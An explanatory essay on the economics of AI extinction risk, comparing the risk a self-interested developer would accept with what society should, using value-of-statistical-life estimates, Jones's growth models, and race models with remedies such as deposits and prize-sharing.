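# How much extinction risk a self-interested AI developer would accept, and how much society should

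## How economists value a risk of death

Many AI researchers think that a system far more capable than any human expert could do enormous good but could also kill everyone. Economists have recently begun to study the choice facing whoever builds one. They borrow the tools that governments use to decide how much money a lower risk of death from road accidents or air pollution is worth. With these tools, they calculate the highest acceptable probability of human extinction from AI, which depends greatly on whether the calculation covers only the developer or everybody.

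The models strip the decision down to two options: the developer launches the system or doesn't. After a launch, everyone dies with probability p, the developer included. With probability 1 − p everyone survives and the benefits arrive. Real developers have other options, such as waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, concedes this, and replies that at some point the risk may stop falling, after which the choice looks like the one in the model. (Later work cites the same paper as Jones 2024.)

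The *private limit* is the highest probability of extinction at which a developer who counts only their own life and gains would still launch. The *social limit* is the highest probability at which launching is still worthwhile once everyone's losses and gains count, and it depends on who "everyone" includes. The limits can differ because of externalities, which are harms or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. For example, a factory's smoke harms the neighbours' lungs, and the owner doesn't pay for it. A self-interested developer leaves out other people's deaths, but also the medicines and cheap goods that other people would get, so the private limit isn't necessarily the higher one.

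*The gap* is the odds of the private limit divided by the odds of the social limit, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If the private limit were 1% and the social limit 0.01%, the gap would be about 100.

### The value of a statistical life

To find either limit, we need an exchange rate between money and the risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, the risk kills one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one death, so their *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is $10 million. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* uses the same example with $900 per person, which gives a VSL of $9 million. In an example from the US Environmental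 Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, which also gives a VSL of $10 million.

The name misleads people, and EPA has proposed dropping it for that reason. The people in the example have only said what they would give up to make an already small risk slightly smaller, not what price they would put on their own certain death or anyone else's. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, call the VSL a "local tradeoff rate between fatality risk and money". It is local because it comes from small risks and ordinary sums. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that one would expect people to pay much more than the VSL implies to escape a high probability of death.

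### How economists estimate it

Reductions in the risk of death aren't sold on their own, so economists study markets where the risk is bundled with something else, mostly the job market. Suppose two jobs require the same skills and hours, but one has an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Workers who take the dangerous job accept $1,000 for that extra risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the premium for danger from the effects of those other differences. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe this wage premium as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own health and safety.

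The alternative is to survey people about what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* distinguishes willingness to pay for a lower risk from willingness to accept a higher one for compensation, and illustrates the second with a worker who takes a more hazardous job for a higher salary. An AI developer considering a launch is in that worker's position, because launching raises both the danger and the developer's pay.

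The estimates vary a lot. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) bases its official figure on 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, and both extremes come from wage data. EPA fits a distribution to all 26 and uses the mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. It acknowledges that the studies date from 1974 to 1991, that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error, and that people's attitudes to risk and income may have changed since. Much more evidence exists now. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition describes a report that pools 277 studies and more than 4,000 estimates across six groups of countries.

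Other US agencies use higher figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page in effect since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because of inflation and growth in real incomes. For the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for risks that occur in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. These figures differ from the EPA's partly because of inflation since 2022 and partly because the EPA still relies on the older studies.

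These numbers have become politically contentious. In January 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the deaths avoided by rules on fine particles and ozone, but would still estimate what those rules cost businesses (*EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules*). The administration objected that single estimates without ranges suggest more knowledge than the agency has. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL, citing weak supporting evidence and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits", and returned to its earlier method. The law professor Caroline Cecot replies to the EPA in *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (The Regulatory Review) that mainstream economists have not seriously contested the method, and that the costs of regulation are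 uncertain too. Cecot's argument is stronger. An agency with uncertain estimates should publish the range, because leaving the deaths out of the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

A more serious worry for the AI case is the kind of risk involved. EPA lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic, and warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias. Researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of that bias. Wage studies measure dangers that workers chose and were paid to accept. That is fairly close to the developer's situation, but it is a poor match for everyone else, who would face a catastrophic risk they never agreed to.

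### From a whole life to a year of life

A successful AI system might lengthen lives as well as make people richer, so the models also include a dollar value for a year of life. Jones divides a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old American by the roughly 40 years that person has left, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in his paper is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He uses this ratio in all his calculations.

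Dividing the VSL by the remaining years of life assumes that every year has the same value. EPA does not recommend this, saying that it requires large assumptions, some of which empirical studies have contradicted. Some studies find that the VSL peaks in middle age, others that it rises with age, and others that age makes no clear difference. HHS does divide the VSL this way, but it gives less weight to later years by discounting them. Kearsley starts from 40.7 remaining years at age 40, reduces them to 23.1 at a discount rate of 3%, and arrives at $611,000 per year of life. Without discounting, the same HHS figures give about $346,000.

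Consumption has risen as well. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts it at $56,000 per person in 2023 and values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. With the $10 million VSL and the newer consumption figure, a year of life is worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. With the undiscounted HHS figure, it is worth a little over six. Six is therefore still a reasonable round number, though the discounted HHS figure would raise the ratio to nearly eleven.

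### Utility, death and curvature

Dollars are a poor measure of how much better off someone becomes, because an extra $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists therefore convert consumption into *utility*, a number for how good a person's situation is for that person. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. The choice of zero is free, much as a thermometer's zero is, but once death has it, a life worth living must come out above zero. Otherwise the people in the model would prefer to be dead. His formula for the utility of a year of life is

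u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. γ (gamma) is the *curvature*, or how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. At γ = 1 the fraction in the formula is undefined, so the logarithm of c replaces it.

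The constant ū sets the value of life. Jones chooses it so that a year of life at today's consumption is worth six times that consumption. With γ = 2, this makes ū equal to 7, so a year of life today has a utility of 7 − 1, or 6. As consumption grows, the amount subtracted shrinks towards zero, and utility approaches 7 but never exceeds it. Infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than an average American's year is now. Economists call this *bounded utility*, and it holds whenever γ is above 1. When γ is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling and keeps rising slowly as consumption grows.

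### The private limit

The private limit follows from these pieces in a few lines. Let U(without launch) be the total utility of the rest of the developer's life if the system stays off, and U(after a successful launch) the total if it works. A launch gives the developer the better life with probability 1 − p and gives death, which counts as zero, with probability p. The expected utility of launching is therefore (1 − p) × U(after a successful launch). A self-interested developer launches if this exceeds U(without launch), and is indifferent when p equals

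p* = 1 − U(without launch)/U(after a successful launch)

Suppose a successful launch would double an average American's consumption for life and change nothing else. With Jones's ratio of six, utility per year rises from 6 to about 6.69 when γ is 1, to 6.5 when γ is 2 and to 6.375 when γ is 3. The private limits are then about 10%, 8% and 6%. If the launch brought infinite consumption instead, the limit at γ = 2 would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. It could be higher only if the launch also made life longer.

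Jones derived this cutoff for a social planner, an imaginary official who adds up everyone's utility. In his simplest model, the population is fixed, and everyone runs the same risk and receives the same benefit. The number of people therefore cancels out, and the planner's limit is the same as that of any self-interested member of the public. The private and social limits differ when the developer gets a larger or smaller share of the benefits than everyone else, or when the planner gives weight to people not yet born.

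For a modest gain, the trade-off can be put more simply in money. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, his comments on Jones's 2025 paper, Danial Lashkari derives the VSL from the same expected-utility reasoning. He considers someone who is alive with a certain probability and asks how much extra wealth would compensate them for a small increase in their risk of death. Per unit of risk, the answer is u/u′, the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar. This ratio is the VSL, the value in dollars of a person's whole remaining life.

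So in dollars the developer's life is worth VSL without the launch, and VSL + G after a successful one, where G is the developer's own gain. Putting these into the general formula gives p* = G/(VSL + G), or in terms of odds

p*/(1 − p*) = G/VSL

The gap is measured in odds because, on that scale, doubling the gain exactly doubles the limit. The formula assumes that every dollar of G is worth as much to the developer as a dollar is today, which is reasonable if G is the size of a bonus but badly wrong if it is a fortune.

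For a developer who would gain $100,000 from a successful launch and has a VSL of $10 million, the odds are 100,000/10,000,000, or 0.01, so the private limit is just under 1%. Jones does the calculation in reverse. He multiplies a 1% risk by $10 million and concludes that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

The choice of VSL changes the limit, but not enormously. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the limit falls to 0.7%. It is about 1.5% at the lowest VSL in the HHS range and about 0.5% at the highest. Even at the lowest and highest estimates from the EPA's 26 studies, it would be roughly 7% and 0.3%.

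Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A developer who believed either estimate and stood to gain $100,000 should refuse to launch out of self-interest alone. Under the simple formula, the developer would need about $530,000 to accept a 5% risk and about $1.1 million to accept 10%. These sums are probably minimums, because people demand more than the VSL implies when the danger is high.

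The self-interested developer in these calculations is a modelling device, not a description of any founder, engineer or investor. Such a person would see no difference between a 1% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of dying alone in a car crash, and hardly anyone feels that way. Economists use this device because it gives a baseline that doesn't depend on how much people care about others. Jones calls his decision-maker "selfish" and gives future generations zero value in his model, but still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of his scenarios. A developer who cared about others might accept less risk than the private limit, because more lives are at stake, or more risk, because more people stand to benefit.

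Jones's selfish agent is also a typical person, with the same stake in the outcome as everyone else. Lashkari asks in his comments whether private decisions about AI are inefficient and what the externalities are. Answering him requires a model in which the developer's stake differs from the public's, and economists disagree about how much it differs.

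## The view that the gap is very large

On one view, the extinction risk a self-interested developer would accept is millions or even billions of times higher than the risk society should accept. A developer who launches a dangerous system risks their own life and about eight billion others, and may earn a fortune if the system works. If they count only their own life, they weigh that fortune against a single death. Economists expect people to do too much of any activity whose harm falls mostly on others, and proponents of this view consider launching AI systems an extreme example.

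### Extinction as an externality

Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that someone might deploy an AI system even if they believed it could kill everyone. Most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so anyone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society, even if they strongly dislike the idea of human extinction.

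In one of Grace's examples, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. They believe models above some size would threaten humanity, but they don't know what size, and they think there is a 1% chance that this one is large enough. They care a lot about the future of humanity, but not ten times as much as they care about their career, which calling off the project would greatly damage. So they have reason to deploy the model.

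This person isn't selfish in the way Jones's decision-maker is. Suppose they valued humanity's future ten times as much as their career, and calling off the project would end that career. They would accept an extinction risk of up to about 9% (odds of one to ten). To refuse a 1% risk, they would have to value humanity's future about a hundred times as much as their career. Very few people care about strangers in proportion to how many there are, so the argument also applies to many ordinary, decent people.

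Grace also points out that decades may pass between the decision and the disaster. Such a delay would raise the private limit. Suppose the developer from the previous section, who would gain $100,000 and had a private limit of about 1%, has 40 years left to live. If a failed launch killed everyone after 30 years, the developer would already have enjoyed the money and would lose only their last ten years, worth $2.5 million at Jones's $250,000 a year. The developer's limit would then be 100,000/2,500,000, or 4%, even though a child born on the day of the launch would still lose most of a lifetime.

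The economist James Miller usually defends free markets, including in a textbook he wrote, but in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* he explains why AI worries him anyway. He asks his students to imagine cutting off the tip of a little finger while cooking, distracted by television news of an earthquake that has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country. The students admit that if they then called their mother and she asked what was wrong, they would tell her about the finger. Markets mostly work despite this self-interest, because even a baker who cares only about profit has to bake good bread to earn it. But they work badly when a transaction harms people who aren't part of it.

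Harms to others are harder to prevent when they affect more people or arrive later. In Miller's essay, a noisy bakery can settle with its few neighbours by giving them money or free bread. A bakery that pollutes a whole city's air can't negotiate with every resident, but a government can regulate it. If the pollution is global, governments have to cooperate, which they find difficult. If the damage arrives much later, politicians have little reason to prevent it. AI has all these problems, and people also disagree about whether it is harmful at all. Miller writes that it also offers trillions of dollars in profit.

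The comparison with pollution is weak in one respect, because a factory owner can live upwind of the factory but an AI developer couldn't escape human extinction. The externality argument therefore works only if the developer's share of the harm is small compared with the developer's share of the benefits.

A milder version of the argument now appears in official reviews. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report explains that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, such as AI-generated sexual images of people who didn't consent. It adds that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. This passage concerns harm to third parties in general. *Taxing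 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to catastrophes, arguing that firms collect the private gains from the most advanced AI but don't account for catastrophic risk when deciding what to release.

The argument also implies that developers will launch too early. Suppose the benefits of a launch stay the same while safety research halves the odds of extinction every year. A self-interested developer launches once the odds fall to the private limit, but society would rather wait until they fall to the social limit. That would take about ten more years if the gap were a factor of 1,000, and about 20 if it were a factor of a million.

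Sceptics in online debates have replied that a lone egoist can't build such a system. It takes a large organisation, whose members together have a lot to lose because they care about their own lives and their families' lives. That is true, but together they also have a lot to gain, so what matters is the gain per person. If 5,000 employees split $50 billion equally, each receives $10 million and has a private limit of 50%. Most employees also have no say in when their company launches the system, and the few who do probably own much more of the company than the rest.

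### How large the gap would be

The size of the gap follows from the previous section's formula for modest gains. At the private limit, the odds of extinction are G/V, where G is the developer's own gain and V is their VSL. Let S be the total gain to everyone including the developer, N the number of people alive, and F the value of the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

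For society as a whole, the gain is S and the loss is everyone's life plus the future. At the social limit, the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − p) × S = p × (NV + F), so the odds are p/(1 − p) = S/(NV + F)

Dividing the private odds by the social odds gives

gap = sN(1 + f)

where s = G/S is the developer's share of the gains and f = F/(NV) is the value of future people relative to the value of everyone alive today. If future people together count for as much as everyone now alive, f is 1 and the gap doubles. The examples below leave them out, so f is 0 and the gap is simply the developer's share multiplied by the world's population.

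The gap does not depend on the total size of the gains. If an AI system turned out to be worth ten times as much to everybody, including the developer, the odds at both limits would rise tenfold and the gap, as a ratio, would stay the same. A developer with a given share of the benefit is equally far from society's limit whether the benefit is small or enormous.

Suppose a founder would gain $1 billion from a successful launch, the VSL is $10 million, and the world population is 8.2 billion. The founder would accept odds of extinction of up to $1 billion divided by $10 million, or 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. If nobody else gained anything, society would gain the same $1 billion but risk 8.2 billion lives, so the social limit would be about 1 in 82 million. The private odds are therefore 8.2 billion times the social odds, a factor equal to the world population.

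That case is unrealistic, because customers benefit from new products too. In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US economy since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the value they created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If an AI company also keeps 2.2% of the value of its system, and the founder owns 10% of the company, the founder gets 0.22% of the gains. When the founder gains $1 billion, everyone together gains about $455 billion. The social limit is then about 1 in 180,000, and the gap is about 18 million.

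Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century. A company with sole control of a very powerful AI system might keep a much larger share. If it kept 22%, the gap for the same founder would be about 180 million. Fierce competition between AI companies would lower both the share and the gap.

The $455 billion in this example comes to only about $55 for each person alive. An AI system powerful enough to kill everyone would presumably be worth much more than that if it worked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that transforms the whole economy, and finds that a benevolent planner would accept a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28%. In the simple formula, that limit corresponds to total gains of about $230 trillion, or $28,000 per person, though the conversion is rough because the paper uses a different model. If the founder still made $1 billion out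 of the $230 trillion, the gap would be about 36,000, which is far smaller than 8.2 billion but still very large.

| Assumption | Private limit | Social limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the founder gains | 99% | 1 in 82 million | 8.2 billion |
| Everyone together gains $455 billion | 99% | 1 in 180,000 | 18 million |
| The same gains, but an average VSL of $2 million for the public | 99% | 1 in 36,000 | 3.6 million |
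| The planner's limit from *The Economics of p(doom)* | 99% | 0.28% | 36,000 |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what any founder would do. A VSL of $10 million is an American figure and overstates the world average, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on their own safety. Their lives matter just as much, which is a good reason to be wary of using lower values for them. The $2 million in the table is a round number used to show the effect of a lower VSL. Cutting the public's VSL to a fifth makes the gap a fifth as large.

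The 99% figure is the least believable in the table. It assumes that the founder's billionth dollar is worth as much to them as their first, but hardly any billionaire would accept a 99% chance of death for a second billion. A realistic correction lowers the private limit a great deal, but closing the gap would take an enormous reduction. If the founder refused any risk above 10%, the odds at that limit would still be about 20,000 times the odds at a social limit of 1 in 180,000.

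### If someone else will build it anyway

In all these calculations, if the developer doesn't launch, nobody does. Developers may instead believe that if they hold back, a rival will launch.

If a developer is certain that a rival would launch a system with the same risk, it faces the same chance of death either way. Refusing gives up the money without saving anyone. Launching is therefore better at any risk short of certain extinction, so the private limit rises to 100%.

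If the developer is less than certain, the limit rises by less. Let q be the probability that the rival launches if the developer refuses. Refusing leaves a risk of qp, so launching adds only (1 − q)p to the danger. If the developer gets nothing out of the rival's launch, the condition for indifference becomes

(1 − p) × G = (1 − q) × p × V, so the odds are G/((1 − q)V)

The developer with $100,000 to gain would accept an extinction risk of up to about 9%, rather than about 1%, if the rival is 90% likely to launch, and up to 50% if the rival is 99% likely to launch.

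An altruist can reason in the same way. If the rival is certain to launch, everyone faces the same danger whatever the altruist does. Any small advantage of launching first, such as profits the altruist plans to give to charity, is then enough to justify a launch at almost any risk.

But the argument is much weaker for an altruist than for an egoist, because the altruist must account for the small chance that the rival holds back. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50%, the altruist is 99% sure the rival will launch, and the charitable gift would be worth $1 billion. Launching then adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 41 million deaths on average. The gift would justify launching only if the altruist put the chance of the rival holding back below about 1 in 82 million. Nobody can know a competitor that well, so "someone else will do it" is a good excuse only for people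 who don't care about others.

An altruist has a better argument for launching if their own system would be safer than the rival's. If their own launch carries a 10% risk and the rival's carries a 20% risk, launching lowers the total risk when the rival is more than 50% likely to launch. But two developers can each believe that their own system is the safer one.

Two developers who each expect the other to launch may both race to launch, even if both would prefer that nobody did. If they could decide together, refusing would prevent the danger, and the ordinary limits would apply again. AI Impacts describes the same problem among users of AI systems. If many people choose independently whether to use dangerous systems, and all of them expect others to use them enough to destroy humanity in the long run, then even people who would refuse if they were choosing for everyone have reason to use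 them too.

Miller applies the argument to employees. A researcher who believes that AI will probably kill everyone can still justify working on it, because the company would replace them, and quitting helps only to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. One reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* objected that this can't excuse a chief executive, who decides where the company's resources go. The reader is right that the excuse weakens as people become more influential. A junior engineer who resigns barely changes the probability of a launch, while the head of a leading company can change it directly and can also affect whether competitors feel they have to hurry.

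### The "suicide region"

Some economists have built formal models of such a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026; first released December 2025) models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the argument also applies to companies.

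The longer the players spend on safety research, the higher the probability π that the system is safe, with diminishing returns. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I and wins a prize worth B if the system is safe. (Tan writes V for the prize, which here already stands for the VSL.) In the main case, the other player, the follower, wins nothing. If the system is unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

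leader: πB − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

Each player prefers leading to following if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes πB > I. A player therefore deploys whenever the prize, B, exceeds I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

A player without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which has a payoff of zero, and would wait until the prize exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a player deploys despite expecting to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed, because following would be even worse.

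Suppose the investment cost is 1, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. Players in a race deploy once the prize exceeds 1.1, while a player without a rival waits until it exceeds 12.2. If the prize is 5, the leader's expected payoff is −6.5 and the follower's is −10, though both would get zero if neither deployed. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the threshold in the race is still 1.1, but the threshold for a player without a rival rises to about 112, so the suicide region between the two thresholds becomes much larger. Because a worse catastrophe doesn't change the threshold in the race, Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster that alerted everyone to the danger wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

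The race becomes more intense if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 90% and the rival's at 80%, with a loss of 100 from a catastrophe. Deploying before the rival reduces the expected loss from 20 to 10. That reduction is ten times the investment cost, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. This motive grows with the loss a player fears, so the players most worried about extinction may race the hardest.

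Tan also includes a social planner, who adds up both players' payoffs. The planner therefore counts the loss D twice and waits until the prize exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 23.3 in the example. The difference between private and social interests looks small here only because the planner's society has two members. Even if each player is a government that counts its own citizens' lives in D, the planner leaves out the rest of the world.

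The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys, which rules out both holding back. As Tan acknowledges, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a different conclusion by modelling the choice before the race begins. In their model, when the harm from an AGI disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither side wants to race as long as the other doesn't, so a worse catastrophe does deter people. Tan replies that the real race has already begun.

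I/π is thus the right threshold for players who are sure their rival won't wait, but it is much too low for players who can check that the rival is waiting. Tan accepts part of this point. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was still far from AGI, the leader could wait. But if it showed that the leader was about to deploy, the follower might rush out an unsafe system first.

A large lead can also remove the pressure to race. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, adds a race to Jones's model of growth and extinction risk. Each team chooses how intensively to use AI, and more use brings both more growth and more danger. To overtake a leader with a head start, the follower has to use more AI than the leader does, and so puts itself in more danger. The risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel out of the follower's decision about whether to race.

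In Currie's main example, the loser ends up with 30% less consumption than the winner, and whether the race does any harm depends on the size of the leader's head start. With a head start of at least 3.6 units, the leader can choose the level of AI use that is best for society and still win. With a head start of only 1.8 units, the leader has to use 139 units of AI instead of 40 to discourage the follower, which cuts humanity's chance of survival from 67% to 25%. (The draft prints these figures as 0.67% and 0.25%, but its own formula gives the higher ones.) Expected utility falls to 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody used AI. Even the socially best level of AI use carries a 33% risk of extinction, because this version of the model uses logarithmic utility, under which people always want more consumption.

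### Why damages after the fact don't help

Making people pay for the harm they cause, the usual remedy for an externality, fails for extinction because the developer, the victims and the judge would all be dead. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls this a "dangerous externality", since developers could make trillions of dollars and would never be liable for the deaths. The formula for the private limit leads to the same conclusion, because it already assigns a value of zero to the developer's death, and a fine imposed after death wouldn't lower that value.

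A penalty can work only if it takes effect while the developer is alive. Tan proposes that players hand over a deposit before they deploy, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, to bring the players' threshold up to the planner's, and concedes that nobody could afford to post that much.

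This probably overstates the requirement. In Tan's equation, the player loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the scheme Tan describes, anyone who deploys without a certificate is certain to lose it. A certain loss of 2(1 − π)D, which is 20 in the example instead of 200, has the same effect. And to stop one particular launch, the penalty only needs to exceed what the player expects to gain by deploying first, even if that is less than the harm.

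Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. A follower who is sure of a large enough share has little reason to hurry. In the example, a guaranteed share of about 48% would make the players wait as long as the planner would. Tan cites a proposal for such a guarantee, the "windfall clause", under which developers would commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI.

The same approach would work on the billionaire founder. Suppose a tax on successful launches took most of the founder's $1 billion and gave it to the public, so that the total gain stayed at $455 billion. To lower the private limit from 99% to the social limit of 1 in 180,000, the tax would have to leave the founder with about $55. That is the average person's gain, so a self-interested founder would then refuse the same risks as everyone else.

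## The view that the gap is small

A developer who launches a system that kills everyone dies too, and if the system works, everyone else shares the benefits. On this view, self-interest leads developers to accept roughly the risk that society should. Someone with an average share of both the danger and the gains would make the same choice as an official acting for everyone.

Matthew Barnett, who started the AI company Mechanize, argued that the gap is small in a May 2025 comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). Sharpe had described AGI development as a race that nobody wants to be the first to leave. Barnett replied that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, so they can't impose the harm only on outsiders. He added that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would spread far beyond the lab that finishes first. Later in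 the discussion he wrote that "the private incentives already internalize a large chunk of the social calculus". To internalize a harm is to take it into account because you bear it yourself.

Barnett adds that founders and employees hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. Losing this equity makes little difference in the case of extinction, because the formula for the private limit already counts a dead developer's payoff as zero. It matters more in smaller disasters, which the developer would survive but with less money.

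Developers seem to be racing even though, on this view, they share everyone's fate. Barnett attributes this to disagreement about the facts. Some developers expect larger benefits or a smaller risk than others do, and each picks the pace that looks best on their own estimates. Barnett acknowledges that he stands to profit from AI, though he says he formed his views before he was in a position to. For theoretical support, he cites *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the journal version of the 2023 working paper.

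### Why the population cancels out

In Jones's first model, society decides how long to use a dangerous AI. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). With g at 10% and δ at 1%, ten years of use would multiply consumption by about 2.7 and leave about a 90% chance of survival. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how intensively society uses the AI. If humanity survives, everyone then consumes c forever.

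A planner adds up the utility of N people and discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho). Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

Suppose the planner considers one more year of AI use. With probability δ, everyone loses everything they have to live for, which is worth N × u(c)/ρ in total. In return, everyone's consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's utility in every later year. (As before, u′ is the utility of one more dollar.) The planner should stop when the cost of another year equals the benefit:

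δ × N × u(c)/ρ = g × N × c × u′(c)/ρ

N and ρ appear on both sides, so they cancel. What remains is

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and it is about 6 for an average American today. The ratio g/δ compares the AI's benefit with its danger and is 10 in this example. Society should therefore use the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

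The population cancels because it multiplies the gains and the losses by the same number. The last human on Earth, facing the same growth and danger from the same AI, would therefore stop at the same moment as the planner.

How long v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v(c) rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years of AI use, with a total extinction risk of 33%. For comparison, Jones notes that US GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

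If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner doesn't use the AI at all, whatever the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, the planner would still use the AI for nearly seven years at a yearly risk of 1.5%, accepting a total risk of about 10%, but would refuse entirely above 1.67%. Jones says that his two yearly risks are "completely made up". Barnett could still fairly point out that two honest people with identical interests would reach opposite decisions if one thought the risk was 1% and the other thought it was 2%.

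The 33% in this model is the risk at the best stopping point, and someone who couldn't choose when to stop might accept more. A person with logarithmic utility would take a single gamble on a 55-fold rise in consumption at any risk below 40%.

### A single decision to launch

Jones's second model is closer to a developer's decision. The planner either launches the AI or doesn't, and all the danger comes at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful launch raises growth to 10% or, in a more extreme version, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve mortality, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

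To find the highest acceptable risk, we use the earlier formula for p* with the planner's total utility in place of the developer's. At a γ of 2, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c. The planner discounts future years at 2%, half of it for mortality and half for impatience, less an allowance for births. A utility of 7 every year forever would then be worth 7/0.02, or 350. From this we subtract the value of the 1/c terms, which shrink as people get richer. They come to 25 without AI, at 2% growth, and 8.3 with AI, at 10% growth. Total utility is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

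| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility is bounded, so infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little. People without AI would also approach the bound, only more slowly. Because of that slow growth, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 7.1% here, compared with 14% for an average American whose consumption would otherwise never grow. When γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

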